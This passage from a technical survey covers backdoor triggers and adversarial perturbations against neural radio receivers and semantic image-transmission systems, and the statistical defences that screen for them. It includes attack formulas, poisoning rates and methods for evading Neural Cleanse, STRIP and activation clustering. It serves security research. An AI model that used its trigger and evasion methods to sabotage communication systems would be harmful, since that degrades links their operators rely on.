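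They also ran the earlier attacks on the same systems. On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and with the JSCC design of Bourtsoulatze and colleagues, SemBugger caused a loss of 0.75 dB. BASS caused a loss of 4.24 dB with a success rate of 96 per cent, and a version of the 2022 Trojan adapted to reconstruct images caused a loss of 2.85 dB with a success rate of 90 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with the same design, however, SemBugger caused a larger loss (2.10 dB) than a less visible successor to BASS (1.85 dB).

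The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, but the share of training examples carrying a trigger was higher because the published algorithm adds each selected image at all four strengths. Selecting 8,000 of 40,000 images therefore produces 32,000 triggered copies alongside the 40,000 clean images, so 44 per cent of the examples carry a trigger. At a nominal rate of 5 per cent, or 17 per cent by the same count, the attack success rate was only about 50 per cent at 25 dB and 30 per cent at 5 dB. Poisoning on this scale is feasible for an attacker who runs the training but would be hard to hide in someone else's dataset.

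SemBugger's trigger is much harder to see than a patch. Images with and without it had an SSIM of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for BASS and 0.79 for the 2022 Trojan. The pattern also covers the whole image. When the attacker inserted only a randomly cropped sixteenth of the pattern, the attack still succeeded 91 per cent of the time, so covering or cropping part of a suspicious picture is unlikely to help. Adding random noise to the whole picture, a defence Yang and colleagues call semantic smoothing, cut the success rate to below 1 per cent.

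### Distorting the signal before transmission

An attacker can also convert an image trigger into a radio trigger. Sagduyu and colleagues (2022) propose encoding an image with and without the plus sign, subtracting one transmitted signal from the other, and adding the difference to a transmitted or received signal. The source image then stays clean. The encoder is not linear, so a difference computed from one image will not exactly fit another. In other attacks, the attacker avoids this problem by designing the trigger for the signal from the start.

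Salmi and Bogucka's physical attack on modulation classifiers uses the transmitter's power amplifier, which clips any sample whose amplitude exceeds a limit A. The attacker takes samples up to 10 per cent below A and raises them slightly above it, so that the amplifier clips them too. The signals use OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow frequency bands sent at the same time, so clipping the signal at one moment slightly disturbs all the bands. Since amplifiers also clip ordinary OFDM signals, the trigger resembles normal hardware distortion. In simulation, the backdoor still worked when the receiver ran an algorithm that cancels clipping noise.

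Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical because the attacker changes signals before transmission and does not need to open the stored dataset. However, their method also replaces the labels of the poisoned samples, so the attacker must either have access to the labels or supply them, for example by contributing labelled recordings.

At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the attack success rate stayed above 92 per cent at SNRs from −8 to 10 dB. Accuracy on clean signals remained within about 2 per cent of the clean model's.

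At test time the attacker does not know exactly how the amplifier would distort a given signal, so the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the amplifier, uses the network to predict the distortion, and transmits that distortion while the victim is transmitting. The simulation, however, adds the predicted distortion directly to the test signals without modelling a separate channel for it. Salmi and Bogucka justify this by citing the 2019 phase-rotation attack, in which fading left the trigger intact. But in that attack the transmitter rotated its own signal, so the trigger and the signal passed through the same channel. A trigger from a second transmitter arrives with its own delay and fading, so the reported success rates are best read as results for a perfectly aligned attacker.

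### Choosing where in the signal to strike

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) uses a method for explaining a classifier's decisions to choose where to place the trigger. The attack divides each signal into 10 or 20 segments, replaces random segments with ones from other signals, and measures how much each segment contributes to the score of the attacker's target label. It then places the trigger in the segment with the highest average contribution.

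The trigger itself is

t = α·(λμ + (1 − λ)p) / ‖λμ + (1 − λ)p‖

where μ is the median waveform of the target class in that stretch, p is the direction in which the waveforms of that class vary most, λ sets the mix between them, and α sets the strength. The strength was 15 to 24 dB below that of the surrounding signal. The result is a faint imitation of the target modulation scheme in the place where it has the most influence on the classifier.

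The attacker in this scenario has the training data but does not know the model's weights, gradients or architecture. Choosing the stretch still requires the classifier's scores for many altered signals, so the attacker would have to query the model or train a substitute on the same data.

Choosing the trigger's position helped mainly in heavy noise. Against a convolutional network at −16 dB, the attack succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.7 and 41.4 per cent for two earlier attacks. At 16 dB it succeeded 80.3 per cent of the time, about the same as the better of the two. The −16 dB result should be compared with a baseline without the trigger, because the noise there is 40 times as powerful as the signal, and a classifier performing close to chance may favour one label anyway. The poisoning rate of about 4 per cent that Salmi and Bogucka quote is the share of samples within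 a signal that the trigger covers. They do not state what share of the training signals carried the trigger, so the figure cannot be compared with the 5 per cent of the amplifier attack.

Both papers test their attacks against three standard defences. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest added pattern that forces each label and raises an alarm if one label needs an unusually small pattern. STRIP perturbs an input in many ways and flags it if the predicted label hardly varies. Activation clustering looks for separate groups in the network's internal activations. The amplifier attack evaded all three. Its Neural Cleanse scores lay between 0.92 and 1.13, well below the alarm threshold of 2, and the entropy STRIP measures averaged 1.81 for triggered signals and 1.83 for clean ones.

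For the explanation-guided attack, Salmi and Bogucka report the same range of Neural Cleanse scores, the same entropy gap of 0.02 and the same STRIP confidence of 54 per cent. This agreement would be surprising for two different triggers in signals of different lengths, so the two sets of results may not be independent evidence. Both defences did detect one of the earlier attacks. It scored 2.6 on Neural Cleanse, and STRIP separated its signals from clean ones with 95 per cent confidence.

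### A trigger sent over a shared channel

In the attack that Sagduyu and colleagues published in 2026, a separate transmitter adds a trigger to the signals of two users who share a channel. The trigger is a fixed waveform of 100 random complex numbers. The attack does not alter the source image or the legitimate transmitter, and it changes the labels of only the second user's images.

The training program poisons each training step with a set probability. On a poisoned step, it multiplies the waveform by a random channel gain, adds the result to the received signal, and trains the second user's label decoder to output the attacker's class. The second user's reconstruction decoder still learns to reconstruct the true image, and the first user's networks train as usual. Because the gain varies from step to step, the label decoder learns to respond to the waveform at many strengths and phase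 rotations. The attacker therefore does not have to predict the channel at test time, which is difficult for an evasion attacker with a nearby transmitter.

When the trigger is present, the second user's label changes to the attacker's class, while the first user's labels take that class only about as often as expected by chance. The attack did little damage to ordinary traffic, reducing PSNR by 0.12 dB and SSIM by 1.35 per cent on average across all settings. Unlike BASS, it leaves a mismatch, because the receiver gets a correct picture with a wrong label. A defender could look for this mismatch by running an independent classifier on the reconstructed picture.

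Measuring the received power would be less useful. At one of the settings tested, the trigger had a tenth of the legitimate signal's power, which is ten times the noise power at the 20 dB SNR used. But fading in this model makes the combined power of two equally strong users vary from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 70 per cent of its mean. The trigger would add only a few per cent, which is too little to detect against that variation.

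The attack fails when the trigger's timing differs between training and use because the trigger is a random waveform. A sequence of 100 independent random numbers has a correlation of only about 0.1 with a copy of itself shifted by one place, so the label decoder receives what is practically a new waveform.

When the attacker trains with five or ten random offsets, the attack keeps 94.60 or 91.52 per cent, respectively, of its success rate with matched timing. If the matched attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time, for example, the randomised versions would succeed about 85 and 82 per cent of the time. Both results come from a trigger at a tenth of the signal power and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. Sagduyu and colleagues also trained the receiver to keep the correct labels when similar waveforms were present, which reduced the success rate to near chance.

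### The channel itself as the trigger

In the channel-triggered backdoor attack (CT-BA) of Wan and colleagues, the trigger is either a noise level or a type of fading. The training program sends most of each batch of encoded images through a simulated normal channel and compares the outputs with the original images. It sends the rest through the trigger channel and compares those outputs with the attacker's target image. With batches of 128 images and a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, about one image per batch goes through the trigger channel.

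The attack success rate was 100 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent in the JSCC design of Bourtsoulatze and colleagues, with normal operation at 20 dB and the trigger at 0 dB. Ordinary images had a PSNR of 34.53 dB, compared with 34.43 dB for a clean model, a difference small enough to be chance variation between training runs. Two attacks that put their triggers in the image had success rates of about 93 per cent at the same poisoning rate.

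A short calculation suggests why so few examples are needed. In this system a CIFAR-10 image takes up 512 complex samples with an average power of 1. Noise raises the average received power to 1.01 at 20 dB and to 2 at 0 dB. Chance variation over 512 samples is only about 4 per cent, so a single image is enough to distinguish the two conditions. Training has also stored the target picture in the decoder's weights, so the decoder only has to detect that the noise is high, not recover the picture from the signal.

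This also explains why another of Wan and colleagues' systems reproduced the target picture more accurately than ordinary images, even though they set the trigger at −15 dB, where the noise is far stronger than the signal. The target picture reached a PSNR of 57 dB, compared with 47 dB for ordinary images at +15 dB. A clean decoder would produce no recognisable picture at −15 dB, so a sharp one is a strong sign of a backdoor. Wan and colleagues use this in a detection method called noise titration, which feeds the decoder increasingly strong noise.

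Fading triggers were less well concealed. In a channel with noise but no fading, the clean model had a PSNR of 43.26 dB, while models with a fading trigger had between 37.39 and 39.85 dB. This loss of 3.4 to 5.9 dB made the squared error 2.2 to 3.9 times as large. Wan and colleagues still describe the concealment as excellent. Classification accuracy fell from 94.88 per cent to 94.28 per cent at worst, so a test that only checks image labels would support their description, but a PSNR comparison with a clean model would reveal the difference.

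Activating a noise trigger with a jammer takes considerable power. To lower the SNR from 20 to 0 dB, the jamming noise needs about 99 per cent of the signal's power at the receiver, and for a trigger at an SNR of −15 dB it needs about 32 times the signal's power. The waveform in the shared-channel attack worked with a tenth of the signal's power. Jamming on the scale CT-BA needs would be easy to notice, although an operator might blame ordinary interference and not suspect the decoder.

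A fading trigger needs no jammer, but the environment then determines when the backdoor activates. Wan and colleagues also point out that, in a broadcast, other users with similar channel conditions could set off a trigger meant for one victim.

The most important limit on CT-BA is that it assumes the attacker controls the whole training process and delivers the finished system to the victim. The 1 per cent poisoning rate is therefore a setting in the attacker's own training program, not a measure of how much bad data must get past a defender. Someone who can only alter stored images cannot choose which of them pass through the simulated trigger channel. Operators who train with their own trusted code are not exposed to the attack. Inspecting images or transmitted samples will not help those who buy a trained system, because neither contains the trigger.

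### Access and traces compared

The table lists what each attacker must control and what a defender could in principle observe. A defender can use traces in the training data only if they hold that data, and can use a PSNR loss only if they have a clean model for comparison.

| Trigger location | Attack | Access the attacker needs | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | Semantic Trojan (2022) | Training images and labels; images before encoding at test time | Plus sign in the original and the reconstruction; false labels in the training data |
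| Source image | BASS | Training data at both ends; images before encoding at test time | Square in the original; many copies of one picture in the receiver's training data |
| Source image | SemBugger | Whole training process; images before encoding at test time | Faint pattern across the original; PSNR loss of 0.5 to 2.2 dB on ordinary images at 25 dB |
| Transmitted signal | Amplifier distortion | Training signals before the amplifier, and their labels; a transmitter at test time | Slightly more clipping; false labels in the training data |
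| Transmitted signal | Explanation-guided waveform | Training signals and labels; the model's scores or a substitute model; signals at test time | Faint waveform in the same stretch of each triggered signal; false labels in the training data |
| Signal in the air | Shared-channel waveform | Training program and labels; a transmitter with suitable timing | Correct picture with a wrong label |
| Channel | CT-BA, noise level | Whole training process; a jammer to activate the trigger at will | Sharp picture in noise that should ruin it |
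| Channel | CT-BA, fading type | Whole training process; nothing at test time | Same picture for every transmission under that fading; PSNR loss of 3.4 to 5.9 dB on ordinary images |

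## Small perturbations added to the signal at test time

An evasion attacker searches for a disturbance that changes the trained receiver's output and stays within a power limit. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write this search as

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(r + δ) ≠ f(r) and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P_max

where r is the received signal, f(r) the label the classifier gives it, δ the disturbance and P_max the attacker's power limit.

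### Following the gradient

A neural network's decision boundary has no simple formula, so attackers solve this problem approximately. For a small δ, the model's loss L changes almost linearly:

L(r + δ) ≈ L(r) + ⟨δ, g⟩

The gradient g records how fast the loss rises when each I or Q value rises. Two standard attacks follow from it:

δ = √P_max · g/‖g‖₂ (fast gradient method)

δ = ε · sign(g) (fast gradient sign method)

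The fast gradient method uses all the allowed power in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The sign method moves each of the N real values up or down by the same amount ε, which uses a power of Nε². To force a particular label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger than either method. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and scales the total perturbation back whenever it exceeds the power limit.

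Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, applied the sign method with ε = 0.1 to a classifier for four modulation schemes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.88 to 48.15 per cent.

A jammer that transmits random noise of the same power does much less damage than the gradient attack, which raises the loss by √P_max·‖g‖₂. Random noise has a random direction, so its typical effect on the loss is smaller by a factor of √N, where N is the number of real values in the recording, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. For a recording of 128 I/Q samples, N is 256 and the factor is 16. The jammer would need about 256 times the power (24 dB more) to change the loss as much, as long as the linear approximation holds.

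Papers give the attacker's power relative to either the signal (perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR) or the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a tenth of the signal's power, which is a PSR of −10 dB.

### A disturbance with its own channel

Because the disturbance travels through its own channel, H_ar, while the legitimate signal x arrives through H_tr, the receiver gets

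r = H_tr·x + H_ar·δ + n

The change in the loss is now ⟨H_ar·δ, g⟩. If H_ar is a single gain h that rotates the disturbance by an angle φ, the attack's intended effect is multiplied by |h|·cos φ. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees removes it, and 180 degrees raises the classifier's confidence in the right answer. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, an attacker who ignored the channel did almost no damage at low power.

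An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it. Kim and colleagues had more success multiplying each sample of the disturbance by the complex conjugate of its channel gain than dividing by the gain. Multiplying by the conjugate cancels the channel's phase rotation and puts most of the power where the channel is strong, whereas dividing puts most of it where the channel is weakest. Suppose two samples matter equally to the classifier and have gains of 1 and 0.1. Dividing by the gain puts 99 per cent of the power into the weak sample, and multiplying by the conjugate moves the loss about five times as far for the same transmitted power.

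These attacks assume that the attacker knows the classifier, the channel and the exact signal at the receiver, and that the disturbance arrives in perfect synchrony. Kim and colleagues dropped the three knowledge assumptions one at a time:

- Without the exact signal, the attacker computes disturbances for previously collected signals and combines them into one waveform. With 40 such signals and a known channel, this still worked well.
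- Without the exact channel, the attacker simulates many possible channels, computes a disturbance for each, and transmits their main common component. This did more to weaken the attack than not knowing the signal.
- Without the model, the attacker trains a substitute. A substitute with the same architecture as the target cost little further success. With one extra hidden layer in the substitute, the attack was about as weak at high power as one that ignored the channel.

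A substitute model is also harder to obtain in radio. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* that an attacker cannot query a receiver's classifier like an online service, and collects training signals through a different channel from the victim's.

In Kim and colleagues' simulations, a perturbation fitted to one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver. An operator with receivers in several places could therefore check for an attack by comparing their labels. To defeat that check, the attacker has to know all the channels and find one waveform that works through each of them. Kim and colleagues did this for two receivers by adding their channel-corrected gradients.

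Some attackers add the perturbation to their own signal before sending it, so it does not pass through a separate channel. In Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's scenario, the attacker is a transmitter that perturbs its signal so that a hostile jammer misidentifies the modulation. The intended receiver must still be able to decode the message, so *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) measures stealth by the bit error rate rather than by what a person would notice. It concludes that modulation classifiers are vulnerable over the air, but that effects in the receiver can significantly impair the attack.

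### Attacks on links with a learned encoder and decoder

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) attacked a link in which one network encodes each of 16 possible messages as seven complex samples and another decodes them. They measured the block error rate, the share of messages the decoder gets wrong.

The attacker does not know which message is being sent, so the algorithm builds one waveform for all messages. It draws a random message and random noise, adds the current waveform, and checks whether the decoder still succeeds. If so, it computes a small extra disturbance that would cause an error, adds it to the waveform, and scales the result back to the power limit. After ten draws, the waveform raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more harm than Gaussian jamming of equal power.

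To handle unknown timing, Sadeghi and Larsson generated many waveforms against a substitute decoder, kept those that still worked after random time shifts, and extracted their main common direction. The resulting waveform also worked against a convolutional decoder that they had not used to design it.

They then compared the convolutional system with a classical link using BPSK modulation, the Hamming (7,4) code and maximum-likelihood decoding. Without an attack, such a link performs about as well as a learned one. At a PSR of −6 dB, the classical link had a lower error rate than the convolutional system under both jamming and the adversarial waveform, and the waveform raised its error rate no more than jamming did.

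However, the waveform was computed against a neural decoder, so the comparison does not show how the Hamming code would perform against an attack designed for it. A short calculation suggests it would still perform fairly well. Any two of its codewords differ in at least three of seven symbols. With symbols of +1 and −1, pushing a codeword halfway to its nearest neighbor takes an energy of 3, against a signal energy of 7, which is a PSR of −3.7 dB. At −6 dB, even the best perturbation cannot cause an error unless channel noise also contributes.

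Seven years later, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, searched for the waveform with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 100 candidates, a few of which initially come from a gradient method. In each of 250 generations, it sends every message once through simulated noise to count the errors each candidate causes, then breeds new candidates from the best.

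For the same 16-message format at a PSR of −2 dB, the evolved waveform produced a block error rate of about 20 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for jamming. For a smaller format at −6 dB, the rates were about 0.1 per cent for the evolved waveform and about 0.001 per cent for jamming. At a PSR of −2 dB, the evolved waveforms caused roughly two to six times as many errors as two earlier gradient attacks.

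The search overestimates how effective its candidates are, because some of them only benefit from noise that happened to favour them. In one test, the selected waveforms seemed to cause errors in 68 per cent of messages during the search, but only 24 per cent with fresh noise.

The evolved waveforms also transferred to unknown receivers. A waveform built against a single network raised the block error rate from about 2.5 per cent to between 7.4 and 8.0 per cent on three variants of that network, and from 2.4 to 8.7 per cent on a convolutional network. The attack looks more effective here than in Kim and colleagues' test with an extra hidden layer, but the attacker in that test also faced an unknown fading channel.

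Using more substitutes helped the attack mainly when the link was good. At a signal-to-noise ratio per bit of 14 dB, a waveform evolved against four substitutes caused errors in 0.05 per cent of messages, while one evolved against ten caused errors in 1.4 per cent. Using fourteen gave no further gain. In other simulations, the attack still added errors under fading, timing and frequency offsets, and imperfect channel knowledge, though it added fewer when path loss was severe. Ho and colleagues did not test it on radio hardware.

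### Attacks on semantic systems

For image transmission, however, one study found learned joint source-channel coding (JSCC) more robust than classical coding. In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) designed a separate attack for each kind of link and measured the power needed to reduce CIFAR-10 images to a PSNR of 15 dB. Attacking the JSCC link took up to 14 to 16 times as much power as attacking the classical link, which compressed each image and protected the file with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code.

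They explain this by the smoothness of the decoder. If a change of size s in the received signal can change the decoder's output by at most G·s, the attack energy ρ must satisfy

ρ ≥ (√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²

where D₀ and D₁ are the squared errors of the image before and during the attack. Take a 3,072-value image that normally arrives at 30 dB, and suppose G = 1. Pushing it down to 15 dB then takes an energy of at least 66, about 9 per cent of the signal energy over the 768 channel uses in their experiment. Halving G would quadruple the requirement. Training through a noisy channel favours a small G, because a decoder that reacted strongly to small changes would also perform badly in ordinary noise. The derivation treats the decoder as linear for small disturbances, so the bound is approximate.

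This result does not settle whether semantic links resist evasion. At 15 dB, a typical pixel is wrong by 18 per cent of the brightness range, and a viewer would immediately see the damage. An evasion attacker may only want a wrong label, which can take far less distortion. The power comparison also leaves out an advantage of the classical link. When LDPC decoding fails, the receiver can usually detect the failure from the code's parity checks and request the image again, whereas a JSCC decoder always returns some picture.

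In a semantic system, the attacker can disturb the image before encoding or the signal after it. Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026) simulated both in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On the source side, PGD could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Changing every value by the full 8 would give a PSNR of 30 dB relative to the original image. On the channel side, the attacker transmitted a waveform with a tenth of the signal's power. Random jamming was generally less harmful because its energy is not aligned with the directions to which the decoder is sensitive. Training the system on disturbed images gave little protection against disturbances added after the encoder.

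*Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) models an attacker who disturbs both the image and the radio signal, alternately improving the two disturbances while keeping each within its own limit.

Other attacks target the signals that support decoding. *SecDiff* (2025) considers false pilots, which corrupt the known symbols a receiver uses to estimate the channel, and jamming of individual frequency bands. Its receiver uses received power to identify jammed bands, discards them, and fills the gaps with a generative model. This defense is suited to jamming that concentrates power in a few bands, but a weak disturbance spread over the whole signal would be hard to detect with a power threshold.

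### Detecting a disturbance at the receiver

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed two statistical tests. The first uses the peak-to-average power ratio:

PAPR = max|xᵢ|² / mean|xᵢ|²

Each modulation scheme has its own typical range of peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), and small changes to the I/Q values shift that range. A constant channel gain does not affect PAPR because it scales the peak and the average equally, but echoes do because they mix neighbouring samples.

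The receiver runs the test in four steps:

1. It classifies a set of recordings and groups them by label.
2. It computes the PAPR of each recording in a group.
3. It compares their distribution with that of known legitimate recordings, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
4. It raises an alarm if the p-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance, falls below a chosen threshold.

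The second test replaces PAPR with the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ

Ordinary signals tend to produce confident outputs. With three classes, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, using natural logarithms. Signals altered by the sign method produce a wide range of outputs, such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.94.

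The table gives some of the p-values for groups of 50 and 200 recordings. The "legitimate" columns compare two sets of undisturbed recordings.

| Test and scheme | 50, disturbed | 50, legitimate | 200, disturbed | 200, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPR, BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.99 |
| PAPR, QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 | 0.85 |
| PAPR, 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.54 |
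| Entropy, 16QAM | 0.000004 | 0.02 | 1.0 × 10⁻²² | 0.61 |

The PAPR test missed the attack on 16QAM with 50 recordings. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller attribute this to the scheme's many amplitude levels, which make 1,024 samples too few for a stable PAPR. The entropy test separated the groups much more clearly, but the researchers did not test it on signals sent over the air, where the channel also shifts the outputs for legitimate signals.

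The paper reports these p-values but no false-alarm rates. In principle, a threshold of 0.01 should produce a false alarm for 1 per cent of legitimate groups, provided the reference recordings match current conditions. One of the comparisons between legitimate BPSK sets had a p-value of 0.0044, so it would have raised a false alarm at that threshold. A single comparison cannot show whether this was due to chance or a fault in the test.

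Both tests also compare groups of recordings, so they suit sustained attacks better than occasional ones. The QPSK result with 200 recordings corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 between the two distributions. If the attacker disturbed only one recording in ten, the gap would shrink to about 0.023, and the receiver would need roughly 7,000 recordings in each set for the gap to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

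Later detectors assess individual signals. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) uses neural rejection, which allows the receiver to reject a signal as unreliable instead of naming its modulation. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Shield*, have the classifier return a set of plausible labels. Each candidate label y gets the score

s(y) = −log p(y | x)

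and enters the set if the score is not unusually high compared with the scores of correct labels on held-out data. With their error level of 0.1, the set should contain the true label for at least 90 per cent of ordinary signals. If the cut-off corresponds to a probability of 0.2, an output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gives one label, and an output of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives two. An unusually large set suggests an attack.

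In tests at an SNR of 16 dB, the average set size grew clearly with the power of PGD and of the Carlini–Wagner attack, another iterative method. It was a poor indicator of the sign method and of weak disturbances, so Wen and colleagues added a second score that combines several slices of the same signal. They report that this score shifts noticeably even at a PSR of −20 dB. They give no false-alarm rate either. The error level of 0.1 limits only how often the set omits the true label, so ordinary signals could produce suspiciously large sets more often than that.

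Even a low false-alarm rate can make a detector impractical when attacks are rare. If one signal in 10,000 is under attack, and the detector flags 90 per cent of attacked signals and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine.

For semantic links, Fallahreyhani and colleagues estimate how badly a signal is corrupted without knowing the type of attack. The transmitter encodes each image with two networks and sends the two versions over separate resources. The receiver measures how much the versions disagree, allows for the disagreement that noise normally causes at the current SNR, and adds its uncertainty about which version to trust. This estimate controls how strongly a denoising model cleans the signal. At very low SNR, channel noise makes the estimate less informative. Fallahreyhani and colleagues did not simulate an attacker who disturbs both versions while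 keeping them consistent, and they leave attacks on individual parts of the defence to future work.

### Telling a disturbance from a backdoor trigger

A receiver that checks for evasion attacks may miss a backdoor. The phase-rotation trigger of Davaslioglu and Sagduyu leaves every sample's amplitude unchanged, so the PAPR stays the same too. A PAPR test therefore finds no difference between triggered and clean QAM16 signals.

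The false label may still reveal the attack. An ideal QAM16 constellation has a PAPR of 1.8 and an ideal 8PSK constellation has a PAPR of 1, although pulse shaping and noise make the difference less clear. If the backdoored classifier labels the rotated QAM16 signals as 8PSK, a receiver that compares them with its 8PSK reference could notice the mismatch. This check would not help if the attacker used two schemes with similar power statistics, such as QPSK and 8PSK.

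Output confidence is also a less reliable sign of a backdoor. A minimum-power evasion attack moves the signal just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence tends to be low, while backdoor training favors high confidence on signals that contain the trigger. But an evasion attacker can also produce high confidence by using more power to push the signal further past the boundary.

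| Evidence | Evasion | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | No trace | Often false labels or targets in the data; planted behaviour in the weights |
| Received signal | Added waveform, usually fitted to the channel | Rotation, clipping, added waveform or channel condition; power may stay the same |
| Output confidence | Often low if the attacker uses minimum power | Often high |
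| Same recording given to a separately trained clean model | Sometimes misleads this model too | Usually gets the correct label |

The last comparison requires the receiver to store suspicious recordings and the operator to have a second model from a trusted source. If both models make the same mistake, evasion is more likely, though heavy noise could also be the cause. If only the deployed model is wrong, the cause could be a backdoor or a disturbance that failed to transfer to the second model. Finding the same waveform in many misread signals would not show which it was, because the test-time attacks of Sadeghi and Larsson, and of Ho and colleagues, also use one fixed waveform for every message. The operator would then have to examine the training data or the model itself.

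## Screening training data for poisoned samples

An operator who holds the training data can search it for poisoned samples and delete them before training the final model. Since noise can hide a trigger in the raw signal, most screening methods run each sample through a neural network and examine the values inside it. These are usually the activations (neuron outputs) of the last hidden layer in a classifier, or the latent vector in a semantic system. All these methods assume that poisoned samples lie apart from clean ones in this internal representation.

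A backdoored network gives a different output when the trigger is present, so triggered and clean inputs must produce different internal values somewhere in the network. But the difference may be slight, or in a layer the defender does not examine. In a classifier, training also pushes triggered QAM16 recordings towards the same output as genuine 8PSK recordings, which can bring the two groups closer together in the last layers. Separation can be expected only in networks that have learned the backdoor, because a clean network need not react to the trigger more strongly than to any other small change in the input.

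### Scoring outliers with the median absolute deviation

The simplest method measures how far a value lies from the median, m, of all values:

MAD = median(|Xᵢ − m|)

anomaly index = |Xᵢ − m| / (1.4826·MAD)

The activations 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0 have a median of 1.3. Their distances from it are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 2.7, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.2. The anomaly index is the distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD, which estimates the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The index is about 9 for 4.0 and about 1 for 1.0. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD stays at 0.2 if the outlier moves from 4 to 400.

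Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied this score to the last hidden layer of their modulation classifier, with a cut-off of 2. At an SNR of 10 dB, the scores of poisoned recordings shifted clearly when the attacker had poisoned 480 recordings per label. With 48, the scores of clean and poisoned recordings did not differ significantly. An attacker has little reason to poison 480, because about 100 were enough for an attack success rate above 90 per cent.

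In normal data, about 5 per cent of clean points have an index above 2 by chance, which gives about 36 false alarms among 800 clean recordings. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu misstate this as a probability of more than 95 per cent that a point with an index above 2 is an outlier. If 48 poisoned recordings were added to the 800 clean ones and the test caught all 48, more than two in five of the flagged recordings would still be clean.

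### Clustering the activations

Activation clustering uses many activations at once. In its usual form, the defender

1. trains a classifier on the suspect data
2. collects the last hidden layer's activations for all samples with the same label
3. compresses each set of activations to a few numbers
4. divides the samples into two clusters
5. inspects the smaller cluster for signs of poisoning.

The fourth step often uses k-means, which chooses cluster centres c₁ and c₂ to minimise

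Σ min(‖aᵢ − c₁‖², ‖aᵢ − c₂‖²)

where aᵢ is the compressed activation vector of sample i. If the label 8PSK covers 800 genuine recordings and 80 poisoned ones, the smaller cluster should ideally contain those 80. But k-means returns two clusters even when all the data are clean. The defender therefore needs a further rule, such as treating a cluster as suspicious only if it is both small and well separated.

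Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used a different procedure. They first compressed the activations to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It turns the distances between the original vectors x into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2N

Here N is the number of points, and σᵢ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as close. In the compressed map, the similarity qᵢⱼ of two points z is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²). The algorithm moves the points z to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

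KL = Σ pᵢⱼ·log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, to separate clean from poisoned points on the map. With 80 poisoned training recordings, its accuracy exceeded 98 per cent.

An SVM learns its boundary from examples already labelled as clean or poisoned. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu knew which recordings were poisoned because they had planted the triggers themselves, but they do not explain how a defender would get these labels. They also tuned the SVM's settings, and choosing the most accurate settings requires the same labels. A defender also cannot reuse a boundary learned on somebody else's data, because standard t-SNE computes a new map for each dataset.

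The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, and the paper does not state the mix of clean and poisoned recordings used to calculate it. If 80 of 1,600 recordings are poisoned, a detector that labels every recording clean is 95 per cent accurate. A detector with 98 per cent accuracy would make 32 errors, all of which could be poisoned recordings it missed.

The experiment shows that the poisoned recordings formed a fairly distinct group inside the network, even when they were few. Clustering without labels might have found that group, but the experiment did not test this. The result depends on the trigger, since Salmi and Bogucka's amplifier trigger later evaded activation clustering.

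### Measuring distance from a trusted set

A defender with some trusted clean data can look for samples that deviate from it, without needing any poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that works this way for a system trained in two phases. The operator first trains the encoder and decoder on trusted data. Users then upload more data for the second phase, and the detector screens these uploads with the encoder from the first.

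The detector computes the mean latent vector V̄ of the trusted images and measures how far the latent vector V of each uploaded image lies from it, using the Mahalanobis distance:

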